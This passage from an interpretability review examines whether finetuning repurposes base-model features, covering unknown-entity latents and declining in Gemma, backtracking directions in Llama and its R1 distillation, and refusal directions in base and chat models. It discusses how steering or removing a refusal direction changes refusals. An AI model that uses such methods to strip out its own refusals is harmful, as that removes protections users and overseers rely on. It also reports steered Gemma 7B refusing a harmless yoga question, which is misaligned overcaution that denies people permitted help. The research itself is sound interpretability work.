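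Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering on Gemma 2 2B with 400 questions. Steering raised the share of declined questions from 33.0% to 79.0%. Another language model classified the responses, and the researchers had checked its labels against those of two human annotators. When they scored the same steered responses with the original list of stock phrases, the share was 92.3%, so the scoring method accounts for part of the near-100% figure. The effect is still large, and it appeared for all four types of name.

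In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder used a separate dataset and also found directions associated with made-up facts about unknown entities. Steering with these directions changed the model's behaviour.

### The heads that fetch facts

Ferrando and colleagues also looked at what the directions do inside the model. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads copy attributes from there to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head in layer 18 retrieves words including "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams.

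These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the last token of a name reduced this attention, even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. The researchers compared each latent with ten random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than all ten, and the unknown-entity latent lowered it significantly more than nine of them. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity latent outperformed only one of the ten, though the second-best outperformed nine.

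They also asked the model "Are you sure you know the movie…?" and similar questions about the other types. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. The unknown-entity direction moved its answers about known names towards "no", and the known-entity direction moved its answers about unknown names slightly further towards "yes".

The attention tests used plain sentences to complete, and the researchers don't name a chat version, so they were probably steering the base models. If so, the direction already turned fact retrieval up or down before finetuning.

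### The case for repurposing

The argument that finetuning repurposed the signal has five premises:

1. The base model has the direction.
2. In the base model, the direction tracks whether the model recognises a name.
3. Adding the direction makes the chat model decline more often.
4. Removing it makes the chat model decline less often.
5. The model learned to decline for lack of knowledge during finetuning.

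The conclusion is that finetuning connected an old signal to a new behaviour.

The safest of these claims is that the base model has the direction. The SAE's dictionary was trained on base-model activations on pretraining text, so chat finetuning can't have put the latent there, even if the latent is partly a product of the dictionary and its training. Vicentino also shows that an ordinary probe, without an SAE, finds the same kind of information, at least in a finetuned model.

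Whether the latent tracks recognition depends on what "recognition" means, since it may detect unfamiliar spellings or obscure names rather than missing facts. This would barely weaken the argument that finetuning reuses existing mechanisms, which only needs a signal that existed before finetuning and is useful for deciding when to decline. An unfamiliar name is a good reason to decline, even if unfamiliarity is not the same as missing knowledge.

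There is also decent evidence that the behaviour appears during finetuning. Gemma 2's developers wrote that, to reduce hallucinations, they included training data that encourages refusals. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Pickleball", but when a user asked the same thing in chat format, the same model apologised and said it could find no record of such a person.

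But finetuning could have made an existing behaviour more common. Pretraining text is full of people saying that they don't know who somebody is, so a base model could well continue a conversation that way. The Gemma study didn't measure how often the base model declines when its prompt looks like a conversation, so the behaviour described as "learned during finetuning" may only have become more frequent then.

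The evidence from adding and removing the direction is where later work has done most damage.

### Control without use

Steering can show that a direction controls a behaviour without showing that the model uses the direction to produce it. Suppose that the refusal score from the toy model, which makes the model decline when it is above zero, is now

$$r = 1.5\,u + 0.03\,a - 2$$

where $a$ is the activity of the unknown-entity latent and $u$ is the activity of some other signal that the researchers have not found. Both weights are invented. A known name has $u = 0$ and $a = 3$, so its score is $-1.91$ and the model answers. An unknown name has $u = 2$ and $a = 8$, so its score is $1.24$ and the model declines. Now give the known name the latent value of the unknown one. The score rises only to $-1.76$, and the model still answers. But if a researcher steers the latent to 118, the score becomes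 $1.54$ and the model declines. The latent controls the model when pushed hard, even though $u$ normally makes the decision.

The published steering used a strength of 400 to 550, about twice the norm (length) of the residual-stream vector. Che and Li measured the unknown-entity latent in the chat model on 400 questions about unknown names. Without steering, its score at the last token of the name had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. Steering at strength 400 raised it to about 118.

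They then set the latent to different values at that one token. Setting it to 15.5, near the top of its range on real prompts, barely changed how often the model declined to answer (38.5% of the questions, compared with 37.0% without any change). Setting it to 118, far above that range, raised the rate to 49.0%.

On questions drawn from the same pool, the extreme value at one token raised the rate of declining by only 12 points, whereas the published steering raised it by 46. Much of the published effect therefore seems to come from the tokens after the name, where the researchers had also added the direction. An unfamiliar name may not produce a similarly large change at those tokens.

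The random latents partly answer the worry about strength, because they were steered equally strongly. The choice of comparison matters. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that suppressing several features together made the model's performance on unrelated tasks collapse, while random directions that distorted the activations just as much did no such damage. Ferrando and colleagues ran a stricter test by comparing their latents with other SAE latents, not just with random directions. Their result supports the claim that this particular direction controls whether the model declines to answer, but it can't show that the model uses the direction at its normal values.

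The attention results are less open to this objection, because the researchers used a strength of only 100 for them in the Gemma models. By Che and Li's measurements, this would move the unknown-entity latent by about 28, to just above its normal maximum. Ferrando and colleagues published answers at many strengths for only one question, about a player called Leo Barnhorst. The chat model still made up a birthplace at 100, started declining to answer at 200, and at 500 went back to claiming that he was a footballer. The direction may therefore affect fact retrieval at nearly normal values but make the model decline only at abnormal ones.

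### Swapping natural values between prompts

Patching a feature's value from one real prompt into another is a better test of use. Che and Li matched 148 questions about known names with 148 about unknown names of the same kind. The Gemma chat model declined 30.4% of the first group and 58.1% of the second, a difference of 27.7 points. They then asked how much of this difference moves with the feature. Let $Y_0$ be the share declined for known names and $Y_1$ for unknown names. Let $Y_{0\leftarrow 1}$ be the share for known names when the feature has the value from the matching unknown name, and $Y_{1\leftarrow 0}$ the share in the opposite case. Then

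$$\rho_{install} = \frac{Y_{0\leftarrow 1} - Y_0}{Y_1 - Y_0}, \qquad \rho_{remove} = \frac{Y_1 - Y_{1\leftarrow 0}}{Y_1 - Y_0}$$

If the feature carried the whole difference by itself, both would be 1.

Che and Li applied this to the two published latents and to difference-of-means directions they fitted to known and unknown names in the Gemma and Llama chat models. For one of the Gemma swaps, the rate of declining on known names rose from 30.4% to 37.8%, so installation moved 7.4 of the 27.7 points, or 0.27. They also ran a rescue test on some of the features. They edited an earlier layer so that the model declined less, restored the feature's original value in a later layer, and measured how much of the drop in declining this reversed. To check that a feature can pass such tests, they included a set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

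| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Difference-of-means direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference-of-means direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Neither published latent accounts for much of the difference, and none of their four results is clearly distinguishable from zero. But the 95% intervals reach up to 0.34 for installing the unknown-entity latent and 0.39 for removing the known-entity one, so either could still play a moderate role. The comparison with Pythia is also somewhat uneven, because it sets 147 features at six layers against one latent at one layer. If the signal is spread over many latents, each one would look unimportant. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a case like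 this, in which three features could each substitute for the others but the model needed at least some of them.

The known-entity latent did no better in a test of factual recall. Che and Li asked about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as the game Battlefield Play4Free and its abbreviation BFP4F. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. This is evidence against the latent enabling fact retrieval by itself, even though steering with it changes attention.

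The remaining evidence, which does not depend on extreme values, is Ferrando and colleagues' finding that removing the direction from the weights makes the model decline much less. This seems to conflict with the 0.07 that Che and Li got from removing the unknown-entity latent's natural value, but Che and Li changed one token at one layer, while the weight edit affected every token and every layer. In another test, on prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse, Che and Li found that removing a refusal direction at one place reduced refusals by 6 points, while removing it everywhere reduced them by 45. Removing a direction at one place can therefore badly underestimate its effect, perhaps because other components carry the same information or because later layers restore it.

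The weight edit has the opposite weakness, because it removes everything that any component writes along the direction, including information unrelated to names, such as whatever the direction carries at the end of the user's turn. The researchers compared steering against ten random latents but describe no such comparison for the weight edit. Removing ten random latents from the weights would have been easy and would have made the weight edit the best evidence in the study.

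### Other detectors in the chat model

If the chat model doesn't rely on the published latents, it must have another way to distinguish known names from unknown ones. It may have learned a new detector during finetuning, along a direction close enough to the old one that steering along the old direction also activates the new detector.

Finetuning starts from the base model's weights, so it can use the existing signal for whether an entity is known, and there is little need to learn a duplicate. The base-model latents also still distinguish known from unknown entities in the chat model. On 800 names, Che and Li measured AUROCs of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent.

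But the swapping tests weaken this reply. In Gemma, Che and Li's own direction accounts for 0.61 of the difference under removal, compared with 0.07 for the unknown-entity latent. Because they fitted that direction to the chat model, it could include something that finetuning added. It could also be just the base model's signal, spread over many latents of which the published one is a small part. Fitting the same kind of direction to the base model and swapping its values in the chat model would help to decide between these possibilities.

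A base model may also contain many candidate directions for this feature. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a linear detector separated fake entities from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but steering along its direction barely made the model decline and increased fabrication. The paper attributes the increase to a mechanism that copies the name into the output and overwhelms the signal. The direction that did make the model decline was a poor detector, and its cosine similarity with the detector's direction was only 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. Rotating the detector's direction by 15 degrees towards the effective one raised refusals from 13% to 60%. The gap between detection and control existed before instruction tuning. A base model can therefore contain an accurate signal that the chat model does not connect to declining, so it is risky to infer that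 connection from the signal's accuracy.

Ferrando and colleagues found another candidate. Using an SAE trained on the earlier Gemma 2B chat model, they looked for latents that predict whether the model's answer, when it gives one, will be wrong. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73, and on ordinary web text it was active where facts were missing, for example when a fire was still under investigation. It looks like something a base model would learn from news reports, but they identified it in a chat model and did not trace it back to the base model.

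### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles names, and their account partly reverses the earlier one. They built attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the next token. When the model was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a group of "can't answer" features pushed it towards an apology. Features active in nearly any conversation between a user and an assistant switched this group on, and unfamiliar-name features strengthened it. For Michael Jordan, known-entity and known-answer features suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball".

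On this account, the chat model declines by default. In the earlier notation, the refusal score would be something like $r = 2 - 1.5\,k$, where $k$ is the activity of a known-entity feature. For a made-up player, $k = 0$ and the score is 2, so the model declines. For a famous player, $k = 3$ and the score is $-2.5$, so the model answers. Finetuning would then have added a tendency to decline in conversations and connected the known-entity feature to it with a negative weight.

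This mechanism also explains some mistakes. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-entity features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model didn't know the answer. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, the model declined.

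Other interventions mostly fit this account. Activating the known-answer features on the prompt about Michael Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the prompt about Michael Jordan was not enough to make it decline. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers thought they had found only part of the mechanism. The objection to steering in Gemma therefore applies to Haiku as well, although the attribution graphs use the features' actual values on the original prompts.

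If a model declines by default and recognizing an entity suppresses that tendency, then adding the known-entity direction should sharply reduce declining. It did in Haiku, but it reduced declining only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference might come from the models' training or from the methods, since Anthropic's researchers used a whole group of features and a single latent may be a poor substitute for it.

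*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses an SAE to break down the refusal direction into features of style, such as polite phrasing, first-person wording and apology. Only one of these features writes the opening word that carries the causal effect. The SAE had no latent that marked made-up answers. In smaller models, a direction that makes the model decline may therefore have more to do with how a refusal begins than with whether the model knows the answer.

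None of this shows where the mechanism came from, since Anthropic's researchers studied the finetuned Haiku and did not compare it with its base model. The model's "can't answer" features respond to the chat format, which suggests that finetuning shaped them, but a base model trained on many conversations with assistants could have them too.

### The test on the base model

A test of repurposing has to include the base model, and none of Ferrando and colleagues' appendices reports whether the same steering makes it decline. The attention tests are the closest evidence, and they raise another possibility. If the direction already reduced fact retrieval in the base model, finetuning may have taught the chat model to decline whenever little information arrives from the name. The direction would then affect declining through its existing effect on retrieval, and finetuning would have added the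 later step from missing information to declining. Holding the attention patterns fixed while steering the chat model would test this. If the model still declined more often, later layers would have to be responding to the direction in some other way.

To compare the two models directly, an experimenter could ask both the same questions, using a URIAL-style prompt for the base model, and steer both with the unknown-entity direction at a range of strengths that includes its normal values. If only the chat model declined more, that would suggest that finetuning gave the direction a new effect, provided that the base model could decline at all with that prompt. Che and Li's results suggest that neither model may change its behaviour until the steering is abnormally strong. In that case, the direction would be useful for controlling the chat model but a poor guide to what finetuning changed.

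## A feature with a new effect after finetuning, tested on backtracking

Ferrando and colleagues did not report whether their direction also makes the base model decline. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for backtracking in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. A reasoning model backtracks when it abandons a line of reasoning, or expresses doubt about an answer it has just reached, and tries something else, often after writing "Wait". Base models rarely do this. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes their reasoning as more linear, whereas distilled R1 models try many approaches and return to earlier steps.

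Ward and colleagues concluded that the base model already has a feature connected with backtracking, but that only the reasoning model's later layers turn the feature's activity into backtracking. The base network in the toy model likewise had a direction for unrecognised names but did not use it to refuse. A real base model probably uses such a feature for something, since pretraining only rewards what helps to predict text. Finetuning would then add a new effect to those the feature already has.

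### Two directions and two models

To test this, an experimenter finds a direction in each model and steers both models with each direction, giving four combinations. The table lists the expected results for the four kinds of change in the toy model. "Yes" means that steering produces the behaviour.

| What finetuning did | Base direction in base model | Base direction in reasoning model | Reasoning direction in base model | Reasoning direction in reasoning model |
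|---|---|---|---|---|
| New effect | no | yes | no | yes |
| New trigger | no | no | yes | yes |
| Stronger circuit | weakly | yes | weakly | yes |
| New direction | no | no | no | yes |

In the "new trigger" row, the base model's activations on the test texts do not vary along the direction that controls the behaviour, so comparing their averages finds a different direction that has no effect. The same comparison in the reasoning model finds the right direction. Because the base model already links this direction to the behaviour, adding it by hand produces the behaviour in that model too.

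Testing only the base model's direction cannot show whether finetuning created a new trigger or a new direction, because in either case that direction fails in both models.

A negative result for the base model is informative only if that model could have shown the behaviour under the test conditions. This requirement is the main difficulty with the backtracking result.

### Steering Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled successor

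Ward and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 300 prompts in ten categories, and the reasoning model answered them. GPT-4o then marked the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked.

Next, they ran both models over these same texts and recorded the residual stream at layer 10 of 32. In each model they computed a difference-of-means direction:

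$$v = \mathrm{mean}(x \text{ shortly before backtracking}) - \mathrm{mean}(x \text{ over the whole sample})$$

Subtracting the mean of the whole sample, instead of the mean of the text without backtracking, hardly changes the direction. If a fraction $p$ of the sample precedes backtracking, the result is the usual difference in means multiplied by $1-p$. GPT-4o found backtracking in fewer than 2% of sentences, so $p$ should be small.

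"Shortly before" means 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking sentence, a window that usually covers the start of the previous sentence. (In Ward and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong, the window is five tokens long and starts 12 tokens before.) Activations recorded this early can only represent what leads up to the backtracking, while an activation recorded at "Wait" would mostly represent that word. Directions from the earlier window also steered the reasoning model better than directions from the backtracking sentence.

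Finally, they added each direction to each model while it generated text and measured the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Both directions raised this share by similar amounts in the reasoning model, but neither made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. This result corresponds to the "new effect" row of the table.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (an angle of about 42 degrees). This overlap is large, since random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But some overlap is expected, because the reasoning model started from the base model's weights and both models read the same text. The same comparison for an unrelated property might give a similar number. The square of 0.74 is 0.55, so about 45% of the reasoning direction's squared length is perpendicular to the base direction. That part could be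 something finetuning added, or error in estimating two averages. Steering with that part alone would help distinguish these explanations.

The reasoning model wrote the texts, and the base model only read them. The activations are still the base model's own, so finetuning can't have created the direction. The experiment shows that the base model can compute the feature when reading such text, though it might rarely do so when generating its own.

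### What the controls rule out

Any disturbance might make a reasoning model hesitate, so Ward and colleagues compared their base direction for backtracking with five other changes to the reasoning model's activations. They added the average activation, added random noise, and scaled up the existing activations. They also steered with directions for two other reasoning steps, deduction and initialising (restating the problem at the start). The base direction for backtracking increased the model's use of "wait" far more than any of these.

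The directions for other reasoning steps are the most useful comparison. They were found in the same kind of text with the same method but have only a weak effect, so an arbitrary direction from reasoning traces is unlikely to have as strong an effect as the backtracking direction.

Ward and colleagues found that noise increased backtracking somewhat while the answers stayed coherent, and they left the reason open. A possible explanation comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered chat models with SAE latents unrelated to the question, such as one for body positions during a question about probability. Llama-3.3-70B started again, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right", in 7.4% of its responses, and in 3.8% of responses the new attempt was better than the first. Without steering, none of 7,892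 responses contained a restart. Much of this was a reaction to the text already written, since the unsteered model also corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time when the researchers gave it an off-topic opening to continue.

Noise could work the same way on a reasoning model, by spoiling a sentence that the model then corrects. The Llama-3.1-8B chat model restarted and improved in under 1% of responses, so we can't assume that every model of that size will correct itself, but reasoning training may make correction more likely. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), a distilled Qwen model lost almost no accuracy when the experimenters inserted the word "not" at random into its reasoning, while the chat model it came from lost much more.

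This also raises a doubt about the main result, because the backtracking direction might work partly by damaging the reasoning, so that the model then backtracks to fix real mistakes. The other directions should also damage the reasoning, so their weak effect is evidence against this explanation, though they may do less damage. A more direct test would be to check whether the sentence before each added "Wait" contains a mistake.

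Another dull explanation is that the direction simply promotes the word "wait". To turn the final residual stream into a prediction, the model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Multiplying a steering direction by the same matrix shows which tokens it promotes directly, a method known as the logit lens. Ward and colleagues averaged the result over all tokens containing "wait" or "but":

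$$s(v) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} (W_U v)_i$$

Here $B$ is the set of those tokens. This score was not significantly positive for the base direction at layer 10. Directions from later layers did promote the words directly but steered less well. So the layers after layer 10 must convert the direction into a "wait". They might still do this simply, for instance through a few neurons that respond to the direction and promote the word, which the logit lens would not reveal.

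### Steering well and predicting badly

Ward and colleagues found activity along this direction almost everywhere in the reasoning model's text, including many places where no backtracking followed, and they found backtracking where the direction was inactive. If the model backtracks because of this direction, activity along it should instead rise before backtracking and stay low elsewhere. Small strengths also had no effect, and only moderate ones did. They suspect that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

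Che and Li's doubt about unknown names therefore applies here too, since the reasoning model may rely on other signals when nobody steers it. Ward and colleagues don't report removing the direction from the reasoning model, or swapping the direction's natural values between passages that do and don't lead to backtracking. A workshop listing titles the paper *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, but the paper's own word, "representations", fits the evidence better than "mechanisms".

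It is also unclear what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues investigated whether it represents uncertainty, but their results were inconclusive. A later experiment makes that interpretation more plausible. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models from the Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and distilled R1 families. Each time a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they appended a sentence to elicit a confidence rating from 0 to 9, then computed the difference of means between high and low ratings.

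Steering towards low confidence raised the probability of a backtracking word coming next by 0.36 to 0.42, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 0.22 to 0.34. A direction fitted to backtracking itself, by comparing the last answer a model proposes with earlier ones, was about as effective at changing this probability but barely changed the confidence ratings.

Confidence was also effective for steering but a poor predictor. The correlation between a model's confidence rating for an answer and whether it stopped at that answer was only 0.15, out of a possible maximum of about 0.59. Backtracking often has little to do with real doubt. In 84–89% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but repeated it so that it appeared about five to nine times on average. Ward and colleagues' direction could therefore still represent something like confidence despite a poor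 correlation with backtracking. Such a feature would help a base model predict text, because hesitant writers choose different words from confident ones. But Cheng and colleagues' models are all finetuned, so a proper comparison would need a confidence direction from Llama-3.1-8B.

Other parts of the mechanism may be new. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder on the same two models at layer 15 and ranked its 32,768 latents by how much they raise or lower the probability of "wait". Among the 50 that raise it most and the 50 that lower it most, many were shared by both models, but some belonged only to the reasoning model. This suggests that backtracking in this model uses old and new features together, although Troitskii and colleagues warn that the sorting into shared and new latents is unreliable. Backtracking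 is only part of what distillation taught the model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, report that directions fitted in the base model recover almost none of the distilled model's overall gain in accuracy.

### Does the base model only lack the habit?

Alternatively, the base model may connect the direction with backtracking just as the reasoning model does, but be so unlikely to write "Wait" without steering that adding the direction makes no visible difference.

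Suppose that steering multiplies the odds of "Wait" at the start of a sentence by 50 in both models (the numbers are invented). If the reasoning model normally gives the word a 2% chance, steering raises this to about 50%. If the base model gives it a one in 100,000 chance, steering raises this to one in 2,000, so about one in fifty of its 40-sentence answers would contain the word. Counting words would show a huge effect in the reasoning model and almost none in the base model, even though the direction multiplies the odds equally in both and finetuning has changed only the starting odds.

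Several details of the experiment leave this possibility open. Ward and colleagues do not say what text the base model was continuing when they steered it. If it was a bare question, the model may have had little reasoning to backtrack from. They also chose the layer and token window that worked best in the reasoning model, and their published comparison of all 32 layers covers only that model. A different layer or window might work better in the base model.

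The word count is also a rough measure. By GPT-4o's labels, 63% of the sentences flagged by the keyword were real backtracking when the model wasn't steered, and 48% were at the highest steering strength checked. The researchers' own reading confirmed about 83% of flagged sentences, a higher figure partly because GPT-4o had put some backtracking under other labels. Strong steering can also inflate such a count. Some of the features that Troitskii and colleagues steered with made the reasoning model write "wait" over and over.

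Counting "wait" and "hmm" may underestimate how often the base model backtracks. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call self-reflection in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, on 500 maths problems. They found it in about 0.6% of cases, often in different words from those a reasoning model uses. Such a count would miss their example, a numbered step that begins with "Reconsider".

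Zhu and colleagues then gave the base model the start of a reasoning trace written by its distilled successor, cut off just before the successor reflected. The base model then reflected in 18.6% of cases, so its usual rate is low partly because it seldom writes the kind of text that leads to reflection. The successor's rate is close to 100%, but the comparison favours the successor because the researchers cut the text at points where it had reflected.

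Training can also improve a base model's performance without changing its weights. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* reports that adding a trained vector at each layer matched or exceeded the maths accuracy of full finetuning in several cases across four base models. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained similar vectors by reinforcement learning and found that the one at the last layer mostly promotes opening words such as "To" and "Step". Part of the gain may therefore come from how an answer begins. These results fit the idea that base models have skills they don't normally show. But the results concern accuracy rather than backtracking, and a vector trained to improve accuracy need not match any feature the base model had.

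A fairly small experiment could distinguish the two readings. Researchers could give both models the same half-finished reasoning trace, steer them, and measure how the odds of a backtracking word change at the next token, including words such as "reconsider". If steering multiplies the odds by a similar factor in both models, the connection existed before finetuning, which mostly made backtracking more common. If steering has this effect only in the reasoning model, finetuning built the connection. Cheng and colleagues already measure next-token probabilities in this way for reasoning models.

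Until someone does this, there is good evidence that the base model has the direction and that the reasoning model responds to it, but it is much less certain that the base model doesn't respond at all.

### Other model families

Ward and colleagues call their result an "existence proof", and no one appears to have published the full two-by-two test on another model family.

Zhu and colleagues came closest to swapping vectors between a base model and its finetuned successor, though their main experiments include no such swap. They computed difference-of-means vectors for reflection by comparing activations just before "wait" with activations at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, where no reflection followed. This controls for punctuation better than comparing with text in general. They then used the vectors to steer base and reasoning models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

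Steering did affect the base models. On the maths problems, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 44.8% to 56.8% and its average answer length from 1,294 to 2,671 tokens. The extra length alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because when the researchers instead made the model continue by appending "wait" to short answers, the answers grew to 3,986 tokens but accuracy only reached 46.0%.

This looks like a conflict with the Llama result, but the two experiments measured different things. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and length in their steering tests, and a model can write a longer and better solution without ever going back on a step. They also steered differently. They changed each activation $h$ to

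$$h + \alpha\, v\, \langle h, v\rangle$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the component of $h$ along $v$ multiplied by the length of $v$. This enlarges whatever activity along $v$ the model already has and adds nothing where there is none, whereas Ward and colleagues added the same amount everywhere.

The base models may also differ, since Galichin and colleagues report that Qwen2.5's pretraining text contained a lot of conversation data. If that data included worked solutions in which the writer reconsiders earlier steps, a reflection feature could already affect a Qwen base model's output, while the same kind of feature is present in a Llama base model without having that effect. Finetuning would then give the feature a new effect in Llama and strengthen an existing one in Qwen, even though the finished reasoning models behave alike.

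## Features that become active in new situations, tested on refusal and personas

According to Ward and colleagues, finetuning gave the backtracking feature a new effect without changing its activity. Finetuning can also leave a feature's meaning and effect unchanged but make it active in situations where it was inactive, or much more active where it was weak. This is the "new trigger" row of the toy model, and Galichin and colleagues call it feature drift.

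In the notation of the toy model, with $a(x)$ for the feature's activity on a text $x$ and $w$ for its readout, a new trigger means

$$a_{after}(x) \neq a_{before}(x) \ \text{for some texts } x, \qquad w_{after} \approx w_{before}$$

To show that finetuning has made an existing feature active in new situations, an experimenter has to find the feature in the earlier model, where it should have a recognisable meaning. The experimenter then has to compare the feature's activity in both models on the same text, because a model that has become aggressive writes aggressive answers, and almost any model would show more activity on aggression features when processing those answers. Steering the earlier model along the feature should also produce the behaviour. If it doesn't, finetuning must also have changed how the model uses the feature.

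Several of the persona experiments start from a chat model rather than a base model and finetune it again, so a feature that existed before the second finetuning may have formed during the first finetuning rather than during pretraining.

### The refusal direction in base models

Chat models refuse requests that their developers consider harmful. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the mean activations on harmful instructions and subtracted the mean activations on harmless ones, using the tokens that follow the instruction. Adding the resulting direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

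They then asked whether safety finetuning had created the direction. They gave 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to chat models and the corresponding base models, and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In all four pairs of models they show, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both the base and chat models. They concluded that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety finetuning repurposes it.

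This is repurposing because the direction has a new effect. If harmful instructions activate it about equally in the base and chat models, its trigger has hardly changed, and finetuning must have changed how later layers use it.

Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger", even though they named it after refusal. A base model has to distinguish a text about making weapons from one about yoga to predict how each continues. Any direction fitted to the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions will pick up some of that difference in subject matter. The test is therefore good evidence that base models represent something that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but much weaker evidence that they have a feature for refusing.

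### Which latents respond to harmful requests

Galichin and colleagues studied the same behaviour with an SAE and reached a different conclusion about the trigger. They used Gemma 2 2B and the base SAE they had trained at layer 15. In each model, they ranked the latents by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the base model's top 64 latents were also in the chat model's top 64.

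They then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from each set by adding up the latents' directions with the best-fitting positive weights. The table shows the cosine similarity between each rebuilt direction and the real one.

| Number of latents | Base-model set | Chat-model set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

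The chat-model set approximates the direction better than the base-model set at every size, but neither approximates it closely. In a least-squares fit, the squared cosine is the share of the direction's squared length that the combination reproduces, which is 26% for the 64 chat latents and 12% for the 64 base latents. Sixty-four random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reproduce about 3%, a cosine of about 0.17 (less if only positive weights are allowed), so even the base set does better than chance.

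Finally, they added the rebuilt directions to the chat model's activations while it answered 100 harmless requests. With 64 latents, the chat-derived direction made the model refuse about half the time. The base-derived direction made it refuse less than 5% of the time at every size.

Galichin and colleagues interpret this as existing latents becoming active in new situations. All the latents come from a dictionary trained on the base model, so their directions existed before finetuning. After finetuning, harmful requests activate a different set of them.

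The gap in steering may be partly due to the vectors' different lengths. A least-squares fit with a low cosine is also short. At 64 latents, the base-derived vector is 0.34 times as long as the real direction, and the chat-derived vector 0.51 times. Their components along the real direction are then 0.12 and 0.26 of its length. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the vectors before adding them. If they were added at their fitted lengths, the chat-derived vector pushed the model more than twice as far towards refusal. If the model refuses only above some threshold, that vector could cause refusal while the base-derived one had no effect. Steering with both vectors at the same length, over a range of strengths, would show whether length contributes to the gap.

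The overlap of 5 is also hard to interpret, because a latent outside the base model's top 64 may still be active there, only less so than those 64. Supporting the claim of a new trigger requires knowing how active the chat model's other 59 top latents are in the base model, but the paper reports only the overlap. Like the intersection ratio, the overlap needs a baseline, such as the overlap between two halves of the harmful instructions within one model.

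### Why the two results seem to disagree

Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests have much the same effect in the base and chat models, while Galichin and colleagues found that these requests activate mostly different latents in the two models. Both findings can be true because Arditi's team measured a whole direction and Galichin's team measured individual latents.

Suppose the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.4 with each of two latents, A and B, which are at right angles to each other. In the base model, harmful requests raise A by 5, which moves the activation $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ units along the refusal direction. In the chat model, they raise B by 5 instead, which also moves the activation 2 units. Measuring only the refusal direction would show no change between the models, although listing the active latents would show that B had replaced A.

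The two studies also read their models at different places:

| Study | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Newline after the bare instruction | Newline after the instruction, with the opening of the chat template before it |
| Galichin and colleagues | Newline after the bare instruction | Last token of the full chat template |

At the last token of the template, a chat model is about to begin its answer, so most of the computation that determines whether it refuses must already be done. For a base model at a newline, the next line might be an answer, another instruction in a list, or a comment by somebody else, so even if it has a working refusal feature, that feature would probably not activate there. The second study's models and prompts both differ, so either difference could explain the 5 in 64.

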